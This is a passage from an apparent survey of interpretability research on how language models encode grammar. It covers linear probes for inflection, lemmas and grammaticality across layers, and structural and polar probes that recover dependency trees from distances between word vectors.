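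In the models Sadeghi and Becker tested, the probes near the best setting had a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference of means. When they added directions to the residual stream to change the models' output, the most effective directions were closer to the difference of means than the best probes were, for both features in all three models. The best direction for detecting a feature can therefore differ from the direction along which the model writes it.

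## Which grammatical features can be read linearly, and at which layers?

Some grammatical features belong to single words, such as part of speech, number and tense, while others belong to whole sentences, such as grammaticality (whether a sentence follows the rules of its language). Linear probes predict the inflection of English words with about 90% accuracy or more at every layer, but they predict grammaticality much less reliably. Researchers have found it harder to tie either feature to a particular layer than to decode it.

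### The pipeline claim

Before neural networks became standard, software for analysing text usually worked in a fixed order. It tagged each word with its part of speech, parsed the sentence, found the names of people and places, worked out who did what to whom, and then matched expressions that referred to the same person or thing. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, trained probes for these tasks on BERT and found that the layers that mattered most for each task came in the same order. Many researchers came to describe BERT as holding surface features in its lower layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top.

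Tenney and colleagues measured a layer's importance in two ways. One was to let the probe read a weighted sum of all the layers,

$$h=\gamma\sum_{l=0}^{L}s_l\,x_l,$$

where $\gamma$ is a scale factor and the weights $s_l$ are positive and add up to 1. Training sets the weights together with the probe, and $\sum_l l\,s_l$ then gives the average layer, or centre of gravity, for the task. Such weights are hard to interpret because each layer's vector contains most of what earlier blocks wrote. A large weight on layer 8 may help the probe read something that layer 3 added.

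The other measure, cumulative scoring, deals with this overlap. It uses a series of probes, the first reading only the embedding, the next the embedding and layer 1, and so on. If $S_l$ is the score of the probe that reads layers 0 to $l$, the gain from layer $l$ is $\Delta_l=S_l-S_{l-1}$, and the expected layer is

$$\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L} l\,\Delta_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Delta_l}.$$

Suppose a probe scores 89% on the embedding alone, 93% with layer 1 added, and 95% with layer 2 added, with no improvement from later layers. The expected layer is $(1\times4+2\times2)/6$, or about 1.3. The calculation does not include the 89% from the embedding alone.

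The probe in Tenney and colleagues' study tagged 89% of words correctly from the embedding. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe can learn it from the word alone. The expected layer for part of speech therefore describes only where BERT resolves the remaining cases, such as whether "walk" is a noun or a verb. The probes were small nonlinear networks, so their scores don't show that the features can be read linearly. Tenney and colleagues cautioned that finding a pattern with a probe does not show how the model uses it, and that the order of the steps could change on single sentences.

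Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, concluded that the existing evidence did not establish a separation by layer. Using GridLoc, a probe that also accounts for token position, training round and random seed, they found stronger regularities than those associated with depth. The idea that simpler features become available in earlier layers may still be roughly right for some tasks, but it is no longer a safe guide to where features are found in BERT.

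### Inflection and word identity in 25 models

Li and Subramani asked a narrower question about a much wider range of models, probing 25 of them, from BERT Base to Qwen2.5-7B, in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. At each layer, one probe predicted a word's inflection and another its lemma, the dictionary form that "walk" and "walked" share. The English data contain 54,816 words with 7,848 lemmas and eight inflection categories.

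The two features behave differently with depth. The table shows the percentage accuracy of linear probes on English for three of the models in the 2026 version.

| Model | Feature | Embedding | 25% depth | 50% depth | 75% depth | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | Inflection | 93.4 | 97.1 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 95.1 |
| BERT Base | Lemma | 85.8 | 77.3 | 66.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Inflection | 91.2 | 97.1 | 97.4 | 97.6 | 96.2 |
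| Llama-3-8B | Lemma | 86.4 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Inflection | 91.5 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 97.3 | 95.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Lemma | 91.6 | 95.2 | 76.9 | 80.8 | 78.1 |

Inflection stays linearly decodable at every layer. The lemma becomes harder to decode linearly in deeper layers, but accuracy falls much more steeply in BERT than in Llama, and in Qwen it rises before it falls.

The inflection results also cover part of speech, at least for nouns, verbs and adjectives, because each of the eight categories belongs to only one of these classes: singular and plural to nouns; base, past and third person to verbs; and positive, comparative and superlative to adjectives. However, the linear probe was less accurate on rare forms than it was overall. Averaged over BERT Base's layers, it labelled 98% of plurals correctly but only 76% of superlatives, of which the test set had 52.

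Li and Subramani also ran a control task with arbitrary labels. At Llama-3-8B's embedding, the probe scored 91.2% on inflection and about 87% on the control task, so its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, was only 4 points. A quarter of the way up the model, accuracy fell to about 46% on the arbitrary labels but rose to 97.1% on inflection. The high score at the embedding is therefore weak evidence that Llama arranges words by inflection there, while the score at a quarter depth is much stronger evidence. Selectivity for the lemma never exceeded 19 points in English at the five depths in the table, as expected, since a probe that can tell words apart can also learn arbitrary labels for them.

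An MLP with 64 hidden units, trained as a nonlinear comparison, did only slightly better than the linear probe on inflection, scoring 98.3% against 97.7% halfway through BERT Base's layers. It often did much better on the lemma. Halfway through Qwen2.5-1.5B's layers, the MLP identified 90% of lemmas and the linear probe 61%, so the activations still encoded the word's identity, but in a form that a linear probe could not fully read.

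The comparison is harder to interpret in the last layers, where the MLP sometimes did worse than the linear probe. On GPT-2 Small, the MLP identified 7.5% of lemmas, while the linear probe identified 53%. The linear probe's accuracy shows that the information was present, so the MLP must have failed to learn how to extract it. The MLP had to sort words into thousands of classes using only 64 hidden units, a restriction the linear probe did not have.

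In the other languages, inflection is harder to read from the embedding than from later layers. A linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B predicted German inflection with 74% accuracy from the embedding and 95% a quarter of the way up the model. For Turkish, accuracy rose from 72% to 92%. The probe read the last piece of each word, and the embedding of that piece has no information about the earlier pieces or the rest of the sentence, so the model's early layers must have added what was missing.

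Li and Subramani also followed OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B through pretraining. In both models, the accuracy for inflection was high early on and stayed high, while the linear probe's accuracy for the lemma fell as training continued.

#### The steering test

To see whether the directions for inflection could be manipulated, Li and Subramani computed a steering vector for each category $i$. They took its mean activation $\mu_i$ and subtracted a multiple of the average of the other categories' means:

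$$s_i=\mu_i-\lambda\,\frac{1}{|C|-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mu_j ,$$

where $C$ is the set of categories. They added the vector to the activations of 1,000 test words, with $\lambda$ between 1 and 100, and checked whether the probe changed its prediction. In most models it did so for 98% to 100% of words at every depth. DeBERTa-v3-Large was an exception, with a sharp drop about three quarters of the way up.

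They also report that steering is weaker in middle layers where very few directions account for most of the variance in activations, even though probes remain accurate there. In the middle of Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, a single direction accounts for at least 90% of the variance. A linear probe can ignore such a direction by giving it almost no weight.

The test measures the probe's output, so it shows little about the model itself. Adding $s_i$ raises a linear probe's score for a category by $w_i\cdot s_i$, and a probe that already separates the categories will usually respond to a vector built from their means. Li and Subramani acknowledge that they did not measure the effect on the models' generated text.

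### How to read a layer curve

A layer curve plots a probe's score against depth. When the score rises between two layers, the blocks between them have made the feature easier to read linearly at the probed token. Attention may have brought information from other tokens, as with number at a masked verb in BERT, or an MLP may have rearranged what was already there, but the curve alone does not show which.

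A flat curve may mean only that the residual stream preserves the feature. Inflection could remain decodable to the last layer even if no block after the third used it. A falling curve also doesn't prove that the information is gone, as the MLP's score for the lemma in Qwen2.5-1.5B showed.

Comparing the heights of two curves is risky when the tasks differ in difficulty. At BERT's last layer, a probe for inflection scores 95% and a probe for the lemma scores 51%, but the first chooses among eight categories and the second among thousands, so the gap does not show that BERT has kept more information about inflection. The shapes of the curves are easier to compare, but peaks can be too slight to matter. BERT Base's inflection score is highest halfway up the network, at 97.7%, but it is only 0.6 points lower at a quarter depth, so the peak is weak evidence that BERT handles inflection in its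 middle layers.

The layer where a feature appears to be located can also depend on the measure. Cumulative scoring credits the layer where the feature first becomes readable, while picking the best single layer favours the one where it is easiest to read. These can be many layers apart, and neither is necessarily where the model uses the feature.

### Grammaticality

A word's inflection is often visible in its form, but grammaticality depends on how words combine. The usual English test is BLiMP, which Alex Warstadt and colleagues published in 2020. It has 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs, such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump". Other sets test which noun "himself" can refer to, where words such as "ever" may appear, and which parts of a sentence a speaker can ask about. A model normally scores a point for each pair in which it gives the grammatical sentence a higher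 probability.

Critics object that the probability a language model assigns to a sentence reflects much besides grammar, including word frequency, sentence length and plausibility. People probably produce sentences with common mistakes, such as "The key to the cabinets are on the table", more often than many elaborate but correct ones. *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (Li and Kim, 2026) therefore looks for grammaticality in the activations of 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters.

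Li and Kim fitted difference-of-means probes 100 times, each time using 1,600 example sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook. They took each sentence's vector from its final punctuation mark at the last hidden layer. They then subtracted the average vector for that punctuation mark, so that the probe could not rely on the difference between a full stop and a question mark. They tested the probes on all 67 BLiMP sets, none of which they had used for fitting.

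A probe counted as successful on a set if its accuracy was significantly higher than that of probes fitted on shuffled labels, and by at least 5 percentage points. Probes succeeded on between 9 of the 67 sets (13.4%), for Pythia-14m, and 63 (94.0%), for Qwen3-14B. For every model except Pythia-14m, they succeeded on at least 27 sets, and they generally succeeded on more sets for larger models.

The standard is modest, since a probe can pass with 55% accuracy and guessing gives 50%. In a later experiment with five of the strongest models, accuracy on English averaged 66.6%. Grammaticality is thus linearly decodable in these models, but the grammatical and ungrammatical classes overlap heavily along the difference-of-means direction.

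Choosing a better layer and probe improves the result. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained logistic regression on ordinary sentences and copies damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They chose the layer on held-out data, and the middle layers generally worked best. Li and Kim used only the last hidden layer, so their study does not show at which depth grammaticality becomes readable. They acknowledge that this choice may have lowered their scores. Grammaticality may become readable early in GPT-2. Li and Subramani cite a 2024 study by Linyang He and colleagues that used minimal pairs and found that the model captures syntactic structure in the first third of its layers.

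#### Why probability often does better

Li and Kim also scored the probe on pairs, as BLiMP does for probability. With $\theta$ as the probe's direction, the probe gets a pair right when

$$\theta\cdot(x_{\text{grammatical}}-x_{\text{ungrammatical}})>0 .$$

Anything that adds the same amount to both scores cancels out. Even so, the probe did worse than probability in small models, by up to 13.4 points. The gap narrowed as models got larger, and the probe did better in some large models, by up to 6.9 points.

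Li and Kim do not isolate the cause, but the two measures use different information. A sentence's probability combines the model's predictions at every token, including the one where the error occurs. The probe uses a single vector at the end of the sentence, so it can detect an error only if that vector retains some trace of it. That trace must also lie along a direction shared by many kinds of errors, and these directions were less general in small models than in large ones.

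Minimal pairs also suit probability, because the two sentences have almost the same words and subject matter. In Wang and colleagues' results for Gemma-2-9B on Dutch, probability ranked 86% of minimal pairs correctly and the probe 84%. When they compared every grammatical sentence with every ungrammatical one, probability was right 63% of the time and the probe 73%. Much of probability's advantage therefore comes from the pairing.

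#### Where the signal appears and how far it transfers

For 40 of the BLiMP sets, annotations mark the critical word, where the ungrammatical sentence first goes wrong. In the pair about dogs, this word is "like" or "likes". Li and Kim fitted separate probes at the critical word, at the token just before it and at the end of the sentence. The token before it is a control. Neither sentence contains an error yet at "dogs", so a probe that could tell them apart there would have to be using some other difference between them. The results at the control token showed nothing beyond noise, whereas probes at the critical word and at the end succeeded on at least some sets in all 25 models.

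Li and Kim then fitted a probe on each of the 40 sets and tested it on all 40. When they left out tests in which both sets concerned the same grammatical phenomenon, the success rate fell by only 4.1 points on average at the critical word and 2.2 points at the end of the sentence. Probes were still more accurate within a phenomenon than across phenomena, by 14.0 points at the critical word and 6.6 at the end of the sentence. A probe fitted on agreement errors thus also detects quite different errors, though less accurately. Similarity in length and vocabulary between the sets explained part of the pattern, but the probes stayed well above chance after Li and Kim corrected for it.

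According to *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2026), language models rely on shared units for different kinds of agreement.

#### Probability and general acceptability

A probe for grammaticality might only be detecting how probable a sentence is, since grammatical sentences are usually more probable. Li and Kim tested this by reversing the relation in the fitting data, drawing the ungrammatical examples from the most probable fifth of the sentences and the grammatical ones from the least probable fifth. A probe that relied only on probability would learn to classify improbable sentences as grammatical, and would then fail on normal test data.

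The largest drop in the probes' average accuracy was 3.19 points, in one of the OLMo 2 models. That is not trivial for probes that often score in the 60s, but accuracy would have collapsed if the probes tracked only probability. Selecting data in which probability favoured the correct answer raised accuracy by at most 1.53 points.

A grammaticality probe might be detecting anything odd about a sentence. Speakers may find a grammatical sentence unacceptable because it is implausible or hard to process. Li and Kim tested grammaticality probes on properties such as plausibility, truth and how easy a sentence is to picture, and 11.2% succeeded. Probes fitted on those properties succeeded on grammaticality 11.5% of the time. Probes fitted on one grammatical set succeeded on another 55.9% of the time, so grammaticality does overlap with the other properties, but only slightly.

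Li and Kim then tried to remove the overlap by projecting a difference-of-means direction for the other properties out of the probe's direction $\theta$. The corrected probes performed almost as well as the originals, whether Li and Kim removed the average direction for all the other properties or only the one most similar to $\theta$. As a check, they projected out the average direction of other grammaticality probes, and accuracy fell to chance. They conclude that the original probe combines grammaticality with some general acceptability, and that grammaticality dominates. But the correction can remove only the kinds of oddness that their datasets cover.

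Wang and colleagues reached a similar result with a different probe. When both sentences in a pair were grammatical but only one was plausible, their probe did substantially worse than probability, as expected if it mostly tracks grammar.

#### Other languages

To test transfer across languages, Li and Kim fitted probes on English and applied them to German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin Chinese in five of the strongest models. In the two Llama models, the English probes succeeded almost as often as probes fitted on the target language. In OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, their success rate fell sharply.

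Wang and colleagues also found that their English-trained probe for Gemma-2-9B did better than probability on unpaired sentences in all six languages they tried, including Japanese and Chinese. Probes trained on other languages transferred less well, which they suggest may be because English dominates the training data. Li and Kim link the strong transfer in Llama to its multilingual training, but Qwen3's developers also trained it on many languages, so multilingual data alone cannot account for a shared direction.

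## Can a sentence's parse tree be read from distances between word vectors?

A grammaticality probe can detect an error in a sentence, but it doesn't show which words the model has linked. These links form a dependency tree, and because each one joins two words, a probe for them has to compare two activations instead of scoring one. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) proposed that a model might store the tree in the distances between its word vectors. They found a linear map under which those distances recovered about four fifths of the links in English news text. Later work has found similar maps in newer models, but their accuracy depends on how far apart the two words are in the sentence and, to some extent, on what the words mean.

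### The structural probe

The distance between two words in a dependency tree is the number of links on the path between them. In "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", one link joins "boy" to "goes", although four words separate them. "Keys" is right next to "goes" but three links away, because the path runs through "holds" and "boy". The distances determine the tree, since two words are linked exactly when their distance is 1.

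The structural probe turns each word's activation into a point, using one matrix $B$ for all sentences. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the activations at words $i$ and $j$ in some layer, the probe's estimate of their tree distance is $\lVert B(x_i-x_j)\rVert^2$. Training looks for the $B$ that brings these estimates closest to the true distances $d_s(i,j)$ in a set of parsed sentences:

$$\min_B\ \sum_{s}\frac{1}{|s|^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big|\,d_s(i,j)-\lVert B(x_i-x_j)\rVert^2\,\Big| .$$

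Here $|s|$ is the number of words in sentence $s$. Dividing by $|s|^2$ stops long sentences, which have many more word pairs, from dominating the sum.

The map $B$ is linear, but the squared distance is not a linear function of the activations. Multiplying it out gives

$$\lVert B(x_i-x_j)\rVert^2=\lVert Bx_i\rVert^2+\lVert Bx_j\rVert^2-2\,(Bx_i)\cdot(Bx_j).$$

A single MLP unit could not compute this, but an attention head could compute the last term, because it takes dot products between linear functions of two tokens' vectors. A model could therefore use such distances, though the probe does not show that any model does.

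To get a tree from the estimates, Hewitt and Manning compute the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One way to find it is to go through the pairs from closest to farthest and link each pair unless a path already connects the two words. The resulting tree for a sentence of $n$ words has $n-1$ links, and the UUAS is the share of the true parse tree's links that are among them.

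These links have no direction, so a second probe estimates each word's depth, the number of links between the word and the root of the tree. This probe has its own matrix $B$ and estimates depth as $\lVert Bx_i\rVert^2$. The root is usually the main verb, here "goes". Of two linked words, the deeper one depends on the other.

Hewitt and Manning tested both probes on BERT and on ELMo, an older recurrent model, using parsed text from the *Wall Street Journal*. The correlations in the table are rank correlations, which measure how well the probe orders distances or depths.

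| What the probe reads | UUAS (%) | Correlation with tree distance | Root found (%) | Correlation with depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 0.27 |
| ELMo's word vectors without context | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Those vectors, averaged with their neighbours' | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Those vectors after a random recurrent layer | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 | 0.75 |
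| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 | 0.87 |
| BERT Base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 | 0.87 |
| BERT Large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 | 0.88 |
| BERT Large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 | 0.89 |

A baseline that links each word to the next finds 48.9% of the links in the parse trees. The random recurrent layer is a stricter baseline. BERT Large beats it by 22.7 points, which is good evidence that training made the trees easier to recover.

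The map needs only a small part of the space. Scores stopped improving once $B$ had 64 to 128 rows, compared with 768 dimensions in BERT Base and 1,024 in BERT Large and ELMo. But even with 64 rows, $B$ has 65,536 weights for BERT Large, so the scores may partly reflect the probe's capacity to learn.

The distances depend on $B$ only through $B^{\top}B$, so $B$ affects them in the same way as rotating the space and then stretching or shrinking each axis. In 2021 Tomasz Limisiewicz and David Mareček introduced an orthogonal version of the probe that learns the rotation and the scaling separately. An axis with a scale of zero has no effect on the estimated tree distance, so the scales show which directions the probe uses.

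### Why the distance is squared

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances between word vectors worked better than ordinary distances, but they did not explain why. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) gave a geometric explanation. Squared distances can exactly match the distances in any tree, but ordinary distances can do this only if the tree is a chain.

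Three words that form a chain in the parse tree can be placed at $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The squared distance is then 1 between neighbours and $1^2+1^2=2$ between the two ends, which matches the number of edges between them in the tree. Ordinary distances also match if the points lie on a straight line at 0, 1 and 2.

Ordinary distances can't match the distances in the tree when a word has three links. In the example sentence, "boy" is linked to "the", "holds" and "goes", which are all two links from one another. With ordinary distances, "the" and "holds" must be 2 apart and each 1 from "boy", so "boy" must lie midway between them. By the same reasoning, "boy" must lie midway between "the" and "goes". That puts "holds" and "goes" at the same point, although they should be 2 apart. Squared distances can match the tree if "boy" is at the origin and the other three words are at $(1,0,0)$,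 $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, since each is then at squared distance 1 from "boy" and 2 from the other two.

The same construction works for any tree. The root is placed at the origin, and each other word is placed one unit from the word it depends on, in a new direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones. A path of $m$ links is then made of $m$ perpendicular steps, so by Pythagoras the squared distance between its ends is $m$. A sentence of $n$ words needs $n-1$ dimensions. Coenen and colleagues also proved that for any power below 2, distance raised to that power can't equal the number of links in every tree, because the match fails when a word has enough links.

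A model could get close to the exact arrangement by adding a random unit vector for each link, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to each other. In 64 dimensions, the squared length of a four-link path would typically differ from 4 by about 0.6.

When Coenen and colleagues applied Hewitt and Manning's probe to BERT Large, the average squared length of a link ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5 depending on the grammatical relation. Every link would have a squared length of 1 if the distances matched the parse tree exactly. They suggested that BERT's representation of syntax includes something quantitative that dependency trees leave out. The variation could also arise because one linear map fits some relations less well than others.

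### Probe or parser?

The structural probe has to get every distance in the sentence right, including those between words many links apart. But finding the tree only requires the linked words to be closer than the others. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, asked why a probe should not be trained to find the tree directly, as an ordinary parser is. They kept the same matrix $B$ and changed only the loss. Writing $d_B(i,j)$ for the predicted distance and $t$ for the true tree, the parser's loss is

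$$\sum_{(i,j)\in t} d_B(i,j)\;-\;\min_{t'}\sum_{(i,j)\in t'} d_B(i,j),$$

where $t'$ ranges over all trees that connect the words. The loss is zero when the true tree is the minimum spanning tree, whatever the distances between unlinked words.

On the last layer of multilingual BERT, the parser had a higher UUAS than the structural probe in seven of nine languages, by 11.1 points in English. The probe had the higher correlation with tree distance in all nine. This advantage disappeared when Hall Maudslay and colleagues built a tree from each method's predictions and counted distances in that tree. The parser's correlation was then higher by an average of 0.0006.

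They tentatively recommend UUAS, which parsing researchers understand well, and argue that anyone who proposes a new measure should explain what it adds. Hewitt and Manning had already acknowledged that other probes would parse better, but they wanted to test the stricter hypothesis that the distances between all pairs of words are a property of the whole space.

The parser gives a better estimate of how much of the tree a linear map can recover, while the structural probe tests whether the activations reproduce the tree's distances. Changing the loss alone can move the UUAS by more than ten points, so a score of 82.5% does not measure how much syntax BERT encodes.

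### Reading the type and direction of a link

"The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat" have the same parse-tree distances between the same words. An ideal structural probe would therefore give identical results for both, although the subject and object have changed places. Depth does not distinguish them either, because in both sentences "cat" and "mouse" are one link below the verb.

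The polar probe, which Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, uses angles as well as distances. For each link, take the difference $e=x_{\text{head}}-x_{\text{dependent}}$, where the head is the word that the other depends on. The probe learns a matrix $B$ under which these differences point the same way for links of the same type and are at right angles for links of different types. It does this by adding to the structural probe's loss a multiple of

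$$\text{average over pairs of links of}\quad \Big(\cos(Be,\,Be')-\mathbf{1}[\text{same type}]\Big)^2 ,$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 for links of the same type and 0 otherwise.

To classify a new link, the probe computes the cosine between the link's vector and the average vector of each type, then chooses the type with the largest absolute cosine. The sign of that cosine gives the link's direction, because subtracting the head from the dependent instead of the reverse flips the vector and makes the cosine negative.

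Diego-Simón and colleagues tested the polar probe on BERT Large and two GPT-style models with about 7 billion parameters, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They measured how often two links of the same type had a higher cosine than two links of different types, where chance is 50%. The polar probe reached 95%, the structural probe 74% and the raw activations 80%. A polar probe trained on a randomly initialised model stayed at 50%.

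Another measure was the share of links for which a probe found the right pair of words, direction and type. At layer 16, the best layer in all three models, the polar probe scored 70.2% on BERT Large, 60.6% on Mistral-7B and 62.9% on Llama-2-7B, where it nearly doubled the structural probe's score. UUAS, which measures the share of correct word pairs regardless of direction or type, did not improve, so the gain came entirely from labelling the links.

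Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that raw activations reach 80% because nouns, verbs and other word classes form clusters in activation space. The difference between a noun and a verb then narrows down the type of link before the probe learns anything about their relation. The random model lacks these clusters along with everything else that training produces, so it can't be used to measure how much of the 95% comes from word classes. But word class alone isn't enough to distinguish a subject from an object, since both are usually nouns linked to a verb.

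*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024), a survey, connects the two probes with an explanation it credits to Ethan Chi and colleagues. Tree distance may appear in activation space because the difference between two words' vectors encodes their grammatical relation. If each relation had its own direction, at right angles to the rest, a path through $m$ different relations would have a squared length of $m$. But this cannot hold exactly when relations repeat. Two adjectives that modify the same noun would differ from it by the same vector, so they would land on the same point even though they are two links apart in the tree. The polar probe therefore cannot meet both of its aims exactly.

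Attention weights, which are outside the residual stream, also carry information about grammatical relations. Coenen and colleagues gave a linear classifier only the attention weights between two words, one from each of BERT Base's 144 attention heads. It distinguished grammatically related pairs from unrelated ones with 85.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It identified the type of relation with 71.9% accuracy, compared with 12% for always choosing the most common of the 30 types.

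### Nonsense words

A probe could find many links from meaning alone. Given "boy", "holds" and "keys" in any order, a reader would guess that the boy holds the keys. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) tested how far syntactic probes depend on such clues. They replaced many of the content words in a test set with made-up words, in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". The replacements have the same part of speech and inflection as the originals, and the grammatical words stay in place. The example sentence might become "The plim that drelks the snorbs blays to the glorns", which has the same tree.

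They trained the structural probe and the parser on word vectors for normal text from the large versions of BERT, the closely related RoBERTa, and GPT-2, then tested them on the altered sentences. The parser's UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points across the three models. With BERT, its score was still 20.4 points above a baseline that combined static word vectors with word positions, so most of what the parser had learned did not depend on knowing the content words.

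Hall Maudslay and Cotterell scored the structural probe by its correlation with tree distance, and it did worse. One baseline ignores the words and gives every sentence of the same length the same tree, built from the most common links at that length. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. On GPT-2 the probe scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 obtained by linking each word to the next.

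Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes rely partly on meaning, so their scores overstate how well they isolate syntax. They do not conclude that the models lack syntax, because the probes were not trained on such sentences and may be at fault. The made-up words are also new to the models, which probably receive many of them as odd sequences of word pieces. Some of the drop may therefore come from poor word vectors rather than the loss of clues about meaning. Training a probe on nonsense sentences would help to separate these explanations, but Hall Maudslay and Cotterell did not have enough made-up words to do so.

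### Long and deep links

In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) looked for the properties that make a link hard to recover. They trained structural and polar probes on the same three models as before and tested them on web text and 80,000 artificial sentences.

The distance between words in the sentence affected accuracy most. To isolate this effect, the researchers lengthened simple sentences with adverbs, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", and checked whether the probes still linked the subject to the verb. At a linear distance of three words, accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1 had fallen by about 0.4. The polar probe lost accuracy more slowly than the structural probe.

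Depth in the parse tree also affected the probes' accuracy. In web text, when the head of a link was ten links below the root, the probes did only about as well as distances between raw activations, without a trained map. But depth had less influence than linear distance. In sentences such as "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the innermost subject and verb are the deepest pair but are adjacent, and the probes linked them more reliably than the outer pairs.

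A noun between the subject and the verb caused further errors. When a single phrase separated them, as in "The mouse by the cat moves", the polar probe tended to link the verb to both nouns, and wrong analyses outnumbered right ones. Errors were more common when the two nouns agreed in number or when the verb had the wrong form for its subject. The probe did somewhat better on BERT Large than on the GPT-style models. One likely reason is that only BERT's vector for "mouse" can draw on the verb, which comes later in the sentence.

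These results are less favourable than an early demonstration in *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about Hewitt and Manning's paper. In its four example sentences, the probe on BERT Large kept the subject close to the verb even as more nouns separated them, but it made other mistakes, such as attaching "the" to a verb. Four sentences from one model are weak evidence compared with a test on tens of thousands of sentences.

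By contrast, Diego-Simón and colleagues found little or no relation between the probes' accuracy and how surprising each word was to the model, given the words before it. They infer that probes should be more accurate on nonsensical sentences than on long or deep links. This is consistent with the Jabberwocky experiment, because an unexpected word such as "furiously" in Chomsky's "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously" still has a familiar vector, with a known meaning and part of speech, while a made-up word does not.

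Diego-Simón and colleagues offer several explanations for the errors. Most links in the training data join neighbouring words, so the probe may have learned to favour short links. The model might encode trees in a nonlinear form that a linear map distorts, or it might not represent the difficult trees correctly. Probe accuracy is not enough to tell which explanation is right, and whether it predicts a model's grammatical behaviour is a separate question.

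### One relation at a time

An average over all links also hides large differences between grammatical relations. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) therefore used structural probes to score each relation separately in five models, from BERT Base to the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J.

The probes did best on relations that involve a few fixed words, such as the link between a passive verb and its auxiliary in "was seen". They did worst on links between clauses, such as the one between "burned" and "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". Objects were generally easier to recover than subjects. Frequency did not explain the differences, since adverbial clauses are about as common in the data as passive auxiliaries but much harder to recover.

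In all five models, average accuracy fell steeply over the first few words of distance and then levelled off. For the negation and auxiliary-verb relations, accuracy fell almost exactly in proportion to the logarithm of the distance, but for clauses that serve as objects, as in "I think he needs cookies", distance predicted accuracy poorly. Vigneaux and colleagues also found that a relation was harder to recover when its head words had more varied vectors. If a model represented "subject of" as a fully abstract link, the choice of words in the two places should not matter. The results suggest that the representation is only partly abstract, although a single linear map may also have more difficulty with varied words.

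None of these patterns appeared when the same analysis was run on a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences with shuffled words. The patterns therefore depend on learning from normal word order, not just on which words tend to occur together.

### Structure beyond the dependency tree

Structural probes train on trees that follow a particular annotation scheme, usually Universal Dependencies. Linguists disagree about how to draw some links, and many theories include structure that the scheme leaves out. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, asked whether the probes' distances vary where the scheme's distances do not. They compared three kinds of questions:

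- "What did she see him eat?"
- "What did she expect him to eat?"
- "What did she think he ate?"

In each of the three questions, one link joins the second pronoun to the final verb. If the probe measured only the distances in its training trees, it should put these two words equally far apart in all three.

Compared with "him eat", the distance was longer in "him to eat" and shorter in "he ate". Both differences appeared in all 13 models Chen and Chin tested (1 to 27 billion parameters) and in most of their layers. They were modest, about 0.1 to 0.5 on a baseline of 2 to 3.

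Chen and Chin explain the result with phase theory, part of Chomsky's later work on syntax. In this theory, a sentence is built in stages called phases, and once a phase is complete, later steps can reach only the material at its edge. The subject and verb of "he ate" share a phase that the subject and verb of "him to eat" do not share, so a model that represented phases might place "he" and "ate" closer together than "him" and "eat". Complexity alone would not explain the pattern, since it should lengthen the distance in both phrases.

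A simpler explanation might be surface differences between the questions. "To" separates the words in one question, and "he" is a subject while "him" looks like an object, which might be enough to bring "he" closer to its verb. To address such objections, Chen and Chin replaced the activation at the main verb, such as "think", with one from a different type of question, leaving the words unchanged. According to phase theory, this should move the distance between subject and verb and the distance between "what" and the subject in opposite directions, which happened in 8 of the 13 models. This is evidence that surface differences are not the whole explanation, at least in those models, but it does not distinguish phase theory from other accounts of clause structure.

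### Grammars with a known tree

With natural language, researchers can only compare a probe's tree with one that linguists have drawn. With an artificial grammar, they generate each sentence from a tree, so they know the tree exactly. The words also have no meaning that could reveal the structure. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained transformers on such grammars and found attention patterns resembling a standard parsing algorithm, but they studied the models only after training.

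*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, November 2026) tracks how inside-outside computation emerges during training. Parley's grammar expands a root symbol through two levels of hidden symbols into visible tokens, with eight possible symbols at each level. Every symbol expands into two or three others, by rules that Parley drew at random. The sentences have 8 to 27 tokens and 1,872 possible tree shapes.

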